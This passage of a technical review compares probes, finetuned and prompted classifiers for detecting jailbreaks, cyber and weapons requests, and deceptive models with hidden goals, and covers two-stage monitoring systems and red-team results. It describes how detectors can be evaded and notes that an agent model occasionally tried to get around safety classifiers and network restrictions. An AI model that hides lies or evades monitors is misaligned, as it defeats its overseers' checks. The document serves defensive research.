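Extra harmless tokens cannot lower this score, but they can raise it, because each one might score high by accident. Suppose one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others. An input of 1,000 tokens then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and an input of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, but the same problem appeared in the experiment, where a version with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

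The moving-average probe also takes a maximum as its final step. It did well on Cunningham and colleagues' bioweapon prompts, but here it flagged 14% of long harmless inputs and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest. Distant tokens can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token has less influence than in the maximum-per-head probe. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an attention probe's code, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at ones that take maxima. The search's final design missed 4.8% of long attacks, with a 1.7% false-alarm rate on long inputs.

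Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked equally well but cost 22 times as much, mostly because activations for a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. A developer who can't afford this can get nearly the same result by changing how the probe combines its token scores.

A summary score can hide a detector's failure on long attacks. Kramár and colleagues rank the detectors by a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The plain attention probe has an error of 3.5% on this measure, slightly lower than prompted Flash Lite's 3.7%, although the probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks.

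### What the windowed probe still misses

The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Prompted Flash missed half as many but raised more false alarms on harmless conversations of the same kind. The false alarm rates in this column are all multiples of 1 in 61, so the test set probably has only 61 conversations, and differences of a few percentage points mean little. The probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded, while prompted Flash missed 21%. An attacker can defeat either a finetuned detector or a probe by crafting inputs specifically against it.

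The comparison used language models only as prompted classifiers, so it does not show how a finetuned detector would have done. Flash Lite's results suggest that finetuning on short examples might not be enough. It missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, so its main difficulty was input length, not the type of harm. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were trained on single messages and single exchanges, so inputs this long are outside their training data, as they were for most of the probes. An operator would also have to check whether a detector accepts such long inputs.

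### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Finetuned detectors can fail on short inputs too. Llorente-Saguer measured recall on harmful prompts from three public collections at a false positive rate of 1%, using two sets of harmless prompts to set the threshold. One set was 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. The other was XSTest, 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a computer process. The ranges below cover the three harmful collections.

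| Detector | Recall, Alpaca | Recall, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7–100% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.4–98.5% | 86.9–92.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 80.0–95.4% | 14.5–30.5% |
| Linear probe, average of 12 models | 59.6–86.7% | 76.9–94.1% |
| Latent Guard | 49.1–75.7% | 31.0–60.5% |

ShieldGemma would miss at least two thirds of the harmful prompts if it could flag only 1% of harmless requests like those in XSTest. With 250 harmless prompts, the two or three highest scores determine the threshold, so a few outliers could cause a large drop in recall. But a few outliers can't explain why ShieldGemma's AUROC also fell, from about 0.99 to between 0.76 and 0.86. At that level, it scores the harmless prompt above the harmful one in roughly one in five random pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt.

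The failure is surprising because Zeng and colleagues had chosen training examples on which an earlier model was uncertain. That model may have been uncertain for reasons other than alarming words in a harmless question. The linear probe had higher recall against XSTest than against Alpaca, so XSTest exposes a weakness in some detectors rather than being harder for all of them.

WildGuard's results on XSTest may be near-perfect because its training data resembles the test. If its developers trained it on many harmless requests with alarming words, like those in XSTest, the results would show how well that training worked, not how WildGuard performs under new conditions. Llorente-Saguer does not report comparing the training data with the test. An operator can avoid relying on XSTest by collecting a few hundred harmless requests with alarming words from its own users and setting the threshold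 on those.

With the two harmless sets combined, recall was 99.6% for WildGuard, 93.2% for Llama Guard 3, 79.7% for the linear probe and 30.4% for ShieldGemma. On four instruction-trained models, the probe's average recall rose from 81.3% to 90.8%, close to Llama Guard 3's, when it read the last token of the prompt in its chat format instead of the highest activations across the raw prompt.

Llorente-Saguer tested models whose parameters other people had edited to stop them refusing requests. Simple probes trained on the edited models had nearly the same AUROC as probes trained on the originals, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate was 4 to 13 points lower. Most of the signal that a request is harmful therefore remains after the model stops refusing, at least in the activations for the prompt's own words.

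### Languages other than English

Llama Guard 3 covers English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, but not Chinese, according to *PL-Guard* (2025). In *Libra*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 5,720 Chinese questions with answers from language models, about two thirds of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 39.6% accuracy and ShieldGemma 9B averaged 44.0%. Libra-Guard, a 14B detector they finetuned for Chinese, reached 86.8%.

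The results are clearer when split into the three parts of the test. The third row shows the accuracy a detector would get by calling every answer safe, calculated from the number of safe answers in each part.

| Accuracy | Real questions | Synthetic questions | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 28.5% | 33.9% | 56.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 31.5% | 41.0% | 59.5% |
| Always "safe" | 30.2% | 39.7% | 30.1% |
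| Libra-Guard 14B | 86.0% | 83.4% | 91.0% |

On the real and synthetic questions, the two English-centred detectors, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, did about as well as using no detector. They did much better on the translated questions, which are also in Chinese, so the language can't be the only cause of the poor results. For the real and synthetic parts, Chen and colleagues kept only answers on which two language models had disagreed, and people then labelled them under the team's own safety rules. These answers are therefore unusually hard to classify, and some may not violate the policies that the two detectors learned.

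A study with an English control supports this reading. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) used 100 simple unsafe prompts in English and five other languages. The published scores match F1. Since the set contains no harmless prompts, precision is always 1 and recall is F1 / (2 − F1), which gives these counts:

| Unsafe prompts found, out of 100 | English | Chinese | Bengali |
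|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98 | 85 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98 | 90 | 91 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52 | 45 | 35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83 | 87 | 74 |

Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 8 fewer prompts in Chinese than in English, far too small a difference to explain its sharp drop on Chen and colleagues' test. The smaller detectors declined much more in Bengali. Two detectors that look equally good in English can differ by 30 points in another language, so an operator with an international service has a reason to pay for the larger one. This comparison across languages included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether false alarms also become more common.

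Training in the target language may matter more than model size. A version of Libra-Guard with only 0.5 billion parameters was 81.5% accurate on the Chinese test, about twice as accurate as Llama Guard 3 8B. However, Libra-Guard had the advantage of training under the same safety rules as the test, partly on other questions from the same collection. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes an Nvidia detector finetuned on about 387,000 examples in nine languages, and claims a 31% improvement over Nvidia's earlier English detector on multilingual tests. Neither Chen and colleagues' test nor the one with 100 prompts included a probe.

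### Probes for deception

Evidence of undesirable behaviour is harder to find in long documents, borderline wording and other languages, but it is still in the text. A lie may leave no evidence there, because it differs from an honest mistake only in what the speaker believes. The activations that a probe reads might still reflect that belief.

The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). As Cooney and colleagues describe the method, the training data combines instructions to be either honest or deceptive with short factual statements that have their last five words removed. A linear probe learns to separate the two conditions from the activations of the last five remaining tokens at one layer. In use, it averages its scores over the whole answer. The threshold is intended to give a false-positive rate of 1%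 on ordinary answers to Alpaca instructions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 for the probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code pooled the scores of all tokens in the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. It should have averaged the scores within each answer first, because the probe judges whole answers. Pooling gives a 500-token answer a hundred times the weight of a 5-token answer, so short answers with high averages hardly affect the threshold. With the correct calculation, recall fell to 73.2%.

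*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the probe also raises false alarms on some texts that merely discuss deception. The deception in the original tests was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning, so high recall on those tests is no evidence that the probe can detect a lie the text conceals. The same paper cites a benchmark of seven kinds of lie, on which every detector did worst when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone.

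### Thresholds and unfamiliar lies

Deception probes have more severe threshold problems than other probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that ranked one set of lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. Another probe in the paper had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the kind of lie it was trained on and 0.732 on five other kinds. In 6 of 30 combinations of training and test data, its AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

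In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. Because the probe had no access to Gemini's activations, whatever it detected was in the text, and a finetuned detector could in principle have found it too.

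More varied training data solves some of these problems. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes failed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles that were not in their training data.

Cooney and colleagues compared the probes with a prompted classifier, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the monitored model's answer and written reasoning. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag. Chance is 0.5. On models prompted to lie, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median of 0.85. On models finetuned to lie about a hidden behaviour, its median fell to 0.52, while GPT-5.5 Pro reached 0.82. This second comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro, because Cooney and colleagues had built the finetuned models so that their written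 reasoning revealed what they believed.

A second probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on the model's answer to "Did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The two probes failed for different reasons. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was already near chance on models that had only been prompted to hide the user's gender, so it had never covered this type of lie. The second probe scored 0.85 on those models and did worse only when finetuning had produced the lie.

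### Agents with a hidden task

Results differed with a larger and more varied training set. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a statement the model should be able to identify as false. Nearly all of these statements contradict either something in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on any particular model. The researchers then tested probes on AI agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden one as well. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

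For comparison, prompted language models monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best of these text monitors had 0.977. The gap was far larger at a false positive rate of 1%. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the share of steps flagged after the agent had begun its hidden task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for the text monitor Kimi K3.

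Several features of the test favoured the probes. The text monitors didn't have access to the agent's system prompt, whereas the agent's activations may carry traces of the instructions for the hidden task. A deployed agent that misbehaved on its own would have no such instructions. Some strong commercial models blocked too many requests for a fair comparison. The probes were also trained on all 163,016 transcripts, while none of the text monitors were finetuned for the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not report results for a text monitor finetuned on the same transcripts, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from the activations and how much from the training data.

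### The same words from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no text detector could find. They used eight models finetuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. A model that has a goal and a model that doesn't may deny it in the same words, but only the first is lying. With the written reasoning removed, a finetuned detector of any size would have to give both denials the same score.

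The probes had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. They did less well on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender (0.81 and 0.83) and poorly on one that underperformed in mathematics (0.63). The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for both of Cooney and colleagues' probes on largely the same models. The newer probes had more varied training data, read several layers and many tokens, and used the difference between two answers, so the source of the improvement is unclear. The selection of test cases may also have helped, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise in the model's reasoning and honest denials that the same monitor did not flag.

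A simpler method did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. An operator who can see these probabilities may therefore not need a probe for this purpose, although the best probes caught more on the agent tasks.

A detector can catch some lies from the text alone if it has the relevant knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, which such models often answer falsely. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled the answers by reading only the text. A detector finetuned from a model with the same censorship would probably miss these lies, but one built on a different base model could catch them without access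 to activations.

The eighth model, which the researchers trained themselves, shows the limits of reading a model's beliefs most clearly. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally towards free users. When enterprise customers asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. The probe caught only 2% when free users asked and got the same denial, so an auditor who asked only as a free user would have found almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in the role it adopts for free users, may not believe that it has the goal.

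## Deployed systems: a cheap check first, an expensive one second

An operator can use a probe and a larger detector together. Anthropic and Google have both published designs in which a probe checks every conversation and a language model checks only the few that the probe cannot classify confidently. This avoids most of the cost of running a large detector, but the language model never checks the conversations that the probe clears.

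### What two stages cost

In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage detector as

total cost = C1 + *f* × C2

C1 is the cost of running the cheap detector on a conversation, C2 is the cost of running the expensive one, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that the cheap one passes on. The formula ignores harmful conversations because they make up a negligible share of real traffic. As an illustration, the researchers put a probe at 0.1% of the monitored model's computation. Their expensive detector was a finetuned copy of the monitored model, which costs 100%. If the probe passes on 5% of harmless conversations, the total is

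0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%

Running the full-size detector on everything would double the operator's computation. In this example, the added computation depends much more on the share passed on to the detector than on the size of the probe. Passing on 10% would nearly double the added computation to 10.1%, while a probe that used ten times as much computation would raise it only to 6%.

A better first stage can cancel out the saving if it takes too much compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a detector with one retrained layer takes 4.25% of the full-size detector's compute, so to keep the total at the same 5.1%, it could pass only 0.85% of harmless conversations to the second stage. In their experiments with bioweapon prompts, using either this detector or the moving-average probe as the first stage cut the full-size detector's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss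 of performance. The probe was the better first stage for budgets below 5% of the full-size detector's compute.

### Which conversations to pass on

Cunningham and colleagues sent every conversation that scored above a threshold to a second check and treated the rest as harmless, so the first detector's score alone was never enough to label a conversation harmful. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for Gemini. They treated cases below the lower one as harmless and cases above the upper one as attacks, and sent only the uncertain cases in between to a language model.

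Sending only conversations with middling scores to the second check saves some computation, but the probe's highest-scoring false alarms are then flagged without that check. Suppose that a tenth of the 5% in the example above score high enough to be flagged immediately. Total computation falls from 5.1% to 4.6%, but the service may block 0.5% of harmless conversations based on the probe alone. That is ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest published system refuses. For a service that blocks what it flags, sending everything above a single threshold to the second check seems better. Sending only the middling scores suits an operator who just logs flagged conversations or reviews them later.

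McKenzie and colleagues tested another version of the middle rule on high-stakes conversations. They ranked all cases by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With their finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was the same whether the model read 40% of the cases or all of them. In general, the combination matched language models that outperformed the probe, using a third to a half of their computation. It did not beat the prompted Llama 3.3 70B at its best, but it came close with much less computation.

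This exact rule would fail on ordinary traffic. Half of McKenzie and colleagues' test cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and other cases. On a service where 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the median score belongs to an ordinary conversation, and most harmful ones would score far above the middle 40% of scores. An operator would have to centre the uncertain range on the decision threshold instead. Far fewer conversations lie near that threshold, so the saving could be larger than in the experiment.

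### Why two detectors can beat one

A second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, and it changes nothing if it always makes the same ones. Suppose two detectors each flag 97% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the service blocks only what both flag, it stops 94% of the harmful conversations (0.97 × 0.97) and wrongly blocks 0.25% of the harmless ones (0.05 × 0.05).

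Real detectors fall between these extremes. The two-stage detectors of Cunningham and colleagues sometimes performed slightly better than their expensive detector alone, even though the probe only decided which cases to pass on to it. The researchers attribute this to the probe and the large detector making uncorrelated errors, which let the probe remove more of the large detector's false alarms than of its correct detections. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined their probe with a finetuned Gemma 3 1B, which was worse than the probe on its own. The combination was better than either.

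*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests the explanation more directly by having a probe and two finetuned detectors of different sizes rank the same jailbreak attempts. The two finetuned detectors' rankings agreed more with each other than the probe's did with the larger detector's. Averaging the probe's score with the larger detector's also let fewer attacks through than averaging the two finetuned detectors' scores, and it used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger detector.

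The probe and the finetuned detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so more labels of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. An operator who already has one finetuned detector may gain more from adding a probe than from adding a second one.

### What the probe lets through

With a single threshold, the recall of a two-stage detector is the share of harmful conversations that the probe passes to the large detector, multiplied by the share of those that the large detector flags. If the probe passes 90% and the large detector flags 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% of harmful conversations. With this probe, recall could not exceed 90% even if the large detector were perfect.

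Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker therefore only has to evade the weaker detector. Researchers disagree about how hard that is. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues caution that linear probes are known to be sensitive to attacks designed against them, although such attacks often require access to the model's internals, which users of an online service don't have.

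An operator can look for missed cases by sending a random sample of cleared conversations to the large detector, but this finds them slowly. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its probe misses ten. If the large detector checks 1,000 random cleared conversations a day, it will see a missed one about every three months, and may not recognise it as harmful. Anthropic and Google measured the recall of the systems below on collected attacks and with hired testers, not on real traffic.

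### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), ran two finetuned detectors on every conversation, one on the user's message and one on the reply. It had no first stage that used less compute. The system targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in particular universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field.

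The "constitution" is a safety policy that lists both permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for every category. The researchers then disguised the examples in much the same ways as the bioweapon prompts, and had a model generate further attacks. When the policy changes, they can generate new training data from the revised version.

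The detector for replies scores the text after every token and stops the reply once a score passes the threshold. The service can't take back a stop, so the highest score so far is what counts. Training on that highest score alone is unstable, because only one token in each reply then affects the parameters. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one score to the other:

training score = (1 − *ω*) × current score + *ω* × highest score so far

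They raised *ω* from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of the training.

The prototype used detectors finetuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, none of which described an attack that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

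The prototype achieved this robustness while refusing about 44% of ordinary users' traffic on Claude.ai. Its red-team result is therefore weak evidence about a system that people could use.

To make their system more practical, Sharma and colleagues finetuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote more categories of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. With a policy on chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its detectors together refused 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the detectors added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers calculated this increase from estimated costs per token, assuming efficient caching.

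The 0.38 points represent only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Covering more kinds of harm increases refusals as well as computation. When the researchers applied the improved method to their policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

The same experiments give a rare comparison of finetuned and prompted detectors for a large commercial model. Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify the conversations using instructions alone, written reasoning, or 32 examples. The finetuned Haiku detectors blocked more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less than all three. The finetuned detectors had the advantage of training data that followed the same policy as the test, but an operator with a fixed policy would have it too. Finetuning saved computation compared with prompting here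 because it let a smaller model replace a larger one.

### From two detectors to a probe and one detector

Further testing revealed attacks that neither detector recognised, because one read only the message and the other only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successive replacements for this pair. The first was a single finetuned detector that read each reply together with the message. The second kept that detector and put a finetuned model about a third its size in front of it. The third replaced the smaller model with a probe.

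The table compares the systems. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation for detection | High-risk attacks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for message and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One detector for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
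| Small detector, then large detector | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large detector | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost formula explains well the saving from the last step, which replaces the small detector with a probe. If the large detector uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the small one uses about 0.33 and passes on about 10% of conversations, for a total of 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055. The total is about 7.9 times smaller with the probe, which matches the saving of about eight times that Cunningham and colleagues report.

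They also report a fortyfold saving over the single detector for the whole exchange. Part of this saving comes from a newer underlying model and more efficient software, which had already cut the large detector's cost to a third without probes or a second stage.

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The research paper reports computation only relative to the older systems, so outsiders cannot check this figure.

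### How the probe judges an unfinished reply

The probe scores each reply while the model is writing it, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. This creates a problem when two exchanges start with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the scores for the shared beginning towards 0.5, because one exchange is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless".

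Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position *t* in an exchange its own weight in the training error:

*w*_t = e^(*z*_t) / (sum of e^*z* over all positions)

Here *z*_t is the average of the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens. A raw score is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so 0 means even odds. If *z* is −3 in the harmless beginning and 2 in the harmful passage, each position in the passage gets e^5, or about 148, times as much weight as one in the beginning. The probe can then rate the beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, the same weights produce a large penalty for any confident false alarm.

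The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards and whose work was not in the training data. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. At that setting, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small finetuned detector and nearly as well as the large one, which was finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the averaging, removing the weights or reading fewer layers made the probe worse. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the finetuned detectors did, which is a reason to keep a finetuned detector for the final decision.

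In the full system, the probe also contributes to that decision. For an exchange that it passes on, the final raw score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × detector score

If the probe gives a probability of harm of 0.7 and the detector gives 0.2, the raw scores are 0.85 and −1.39. Their weighted result is −0.16, or a probability of 0.46. A strongly negative score from the detector can therefore outweigh a positive score from the probe, but the probe has slightly more influence when the two scores are equally far from zero.

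### One month of traffic and 1,700 hours of attacks

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means a system processes real traffic without acting on its verdicts. Per million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the finetuned detector, and the system would refuse 500. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have blocked more than a hundred times as many exchanges.

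Anthropic presents the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38 percentage points in Sharma and colleagues' paper, which measured a different version of the system with a different policy. In the newer paper's own comparison, the first generation had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe's clear benefit is that the system needs less compute.

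The 0.05% also includes all refusals, correct or not. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the system caught all of them, then of the 500 refusals per million exchanges, 100 would be correct and 400 would be false alarms. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real proportions, and Anthropic can count only the harmful exchanges it finds.

The red-team test addressed an objection to the 2025 experiments, which was that nobody had attacked the probes themselves. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the complete system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

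With only one success, the comparison with the older systems is uncertain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first generation and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different questions and rewards, so the attempts were not fully comparable.

Paid testing can miss weaknesses that more determined experts find. For the version with two finetuned detectors, no participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the newer system in 1,700 hours, which shows that the system is hard for this kind of tester to break, but not that it is secure.

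### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage detector for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, combining their windowed attention probe with a prompted copy of the same model. Alone, the probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and prompted Flash had 2.04%. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash classified the uncertain 8%, the error was lower than with either alone.

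Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error again, probably because the probe was already right about most of the clear cases and Flash sometimes replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. The larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

The researchers also report that the combination beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If all inputs cost the same, consulting Flash on 8% of them would cost about one twelfth as much as using it on all of them. The two figures probably differ because they come from different threshold settings or because the uncertain cases were shorter than average. There is good evidence that two stages can match Flash at a small fraction of its cost, but the evidence that they detect attacks better is weaker,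 because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers compared the settings on the test data.

Google now uses probes against cyber misuse in Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment. They don't report how many real requests the probes flag or whether a language model checks the flags, so the 8% is a result from tests, not from the live service. They also found no significant reduction in the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

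### Company practice in 2026

Anthropic's more recent models still rely on separate detectors. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, along with a bug bounty programme and controls on who can get an exemption. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says the model's cyber safeguards use a probe to check all traffic and pass suspicious conversations to a finetuned language model. This matches the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, though a vendor's blog is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own documents.

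The policy behind these safeguards changes faster than their design. Anthropic did not allow Claude Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it allows Opus 5 to do so. Opus 5 may not look for them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need such help. In September, Anthropic made the same exception for source code in Claude Fable 5.1. After such a change, the probe may not need retraining if the second stage distinguishes source code from compiled programs.

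Specialist users notice such rules far more than an average refusal rate suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the safety classifiers' trigger rate on FrontierBench, a test of model capabilities, fell from 42% to 5% with the new model, and that the classifiers for OpenAI's Sol never trigger there. Sharma and colleagues also found that false positives rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. An operator who serves chemists or security researchers should measure refusals for those users separately.

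The response to a flag can also depend on the customer. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber section in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitored three classes of use, from clearly prohibited activity to usually legitimate work. A flag did not block the exchange, because Anthropic had restricted the model to vetted security partners.

OpenAI described a different first stage in 2025, quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A "fast, topical classifier model" decides whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a detector that uses more compute examines it. A topic filter doesn't have to recognise bad intentions, so it may still catch a dangerous question reworded to sound innocent. The disadvantage is that every harmless biology question also goes to the second detector, which raises *f* on a service with many scientists.

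Companies also monitor what their models do as agents. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 during internal use and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Like the refusal rates, this figure counts only what the monitoring caught, so it would be lower if an agent evaded the detectors.
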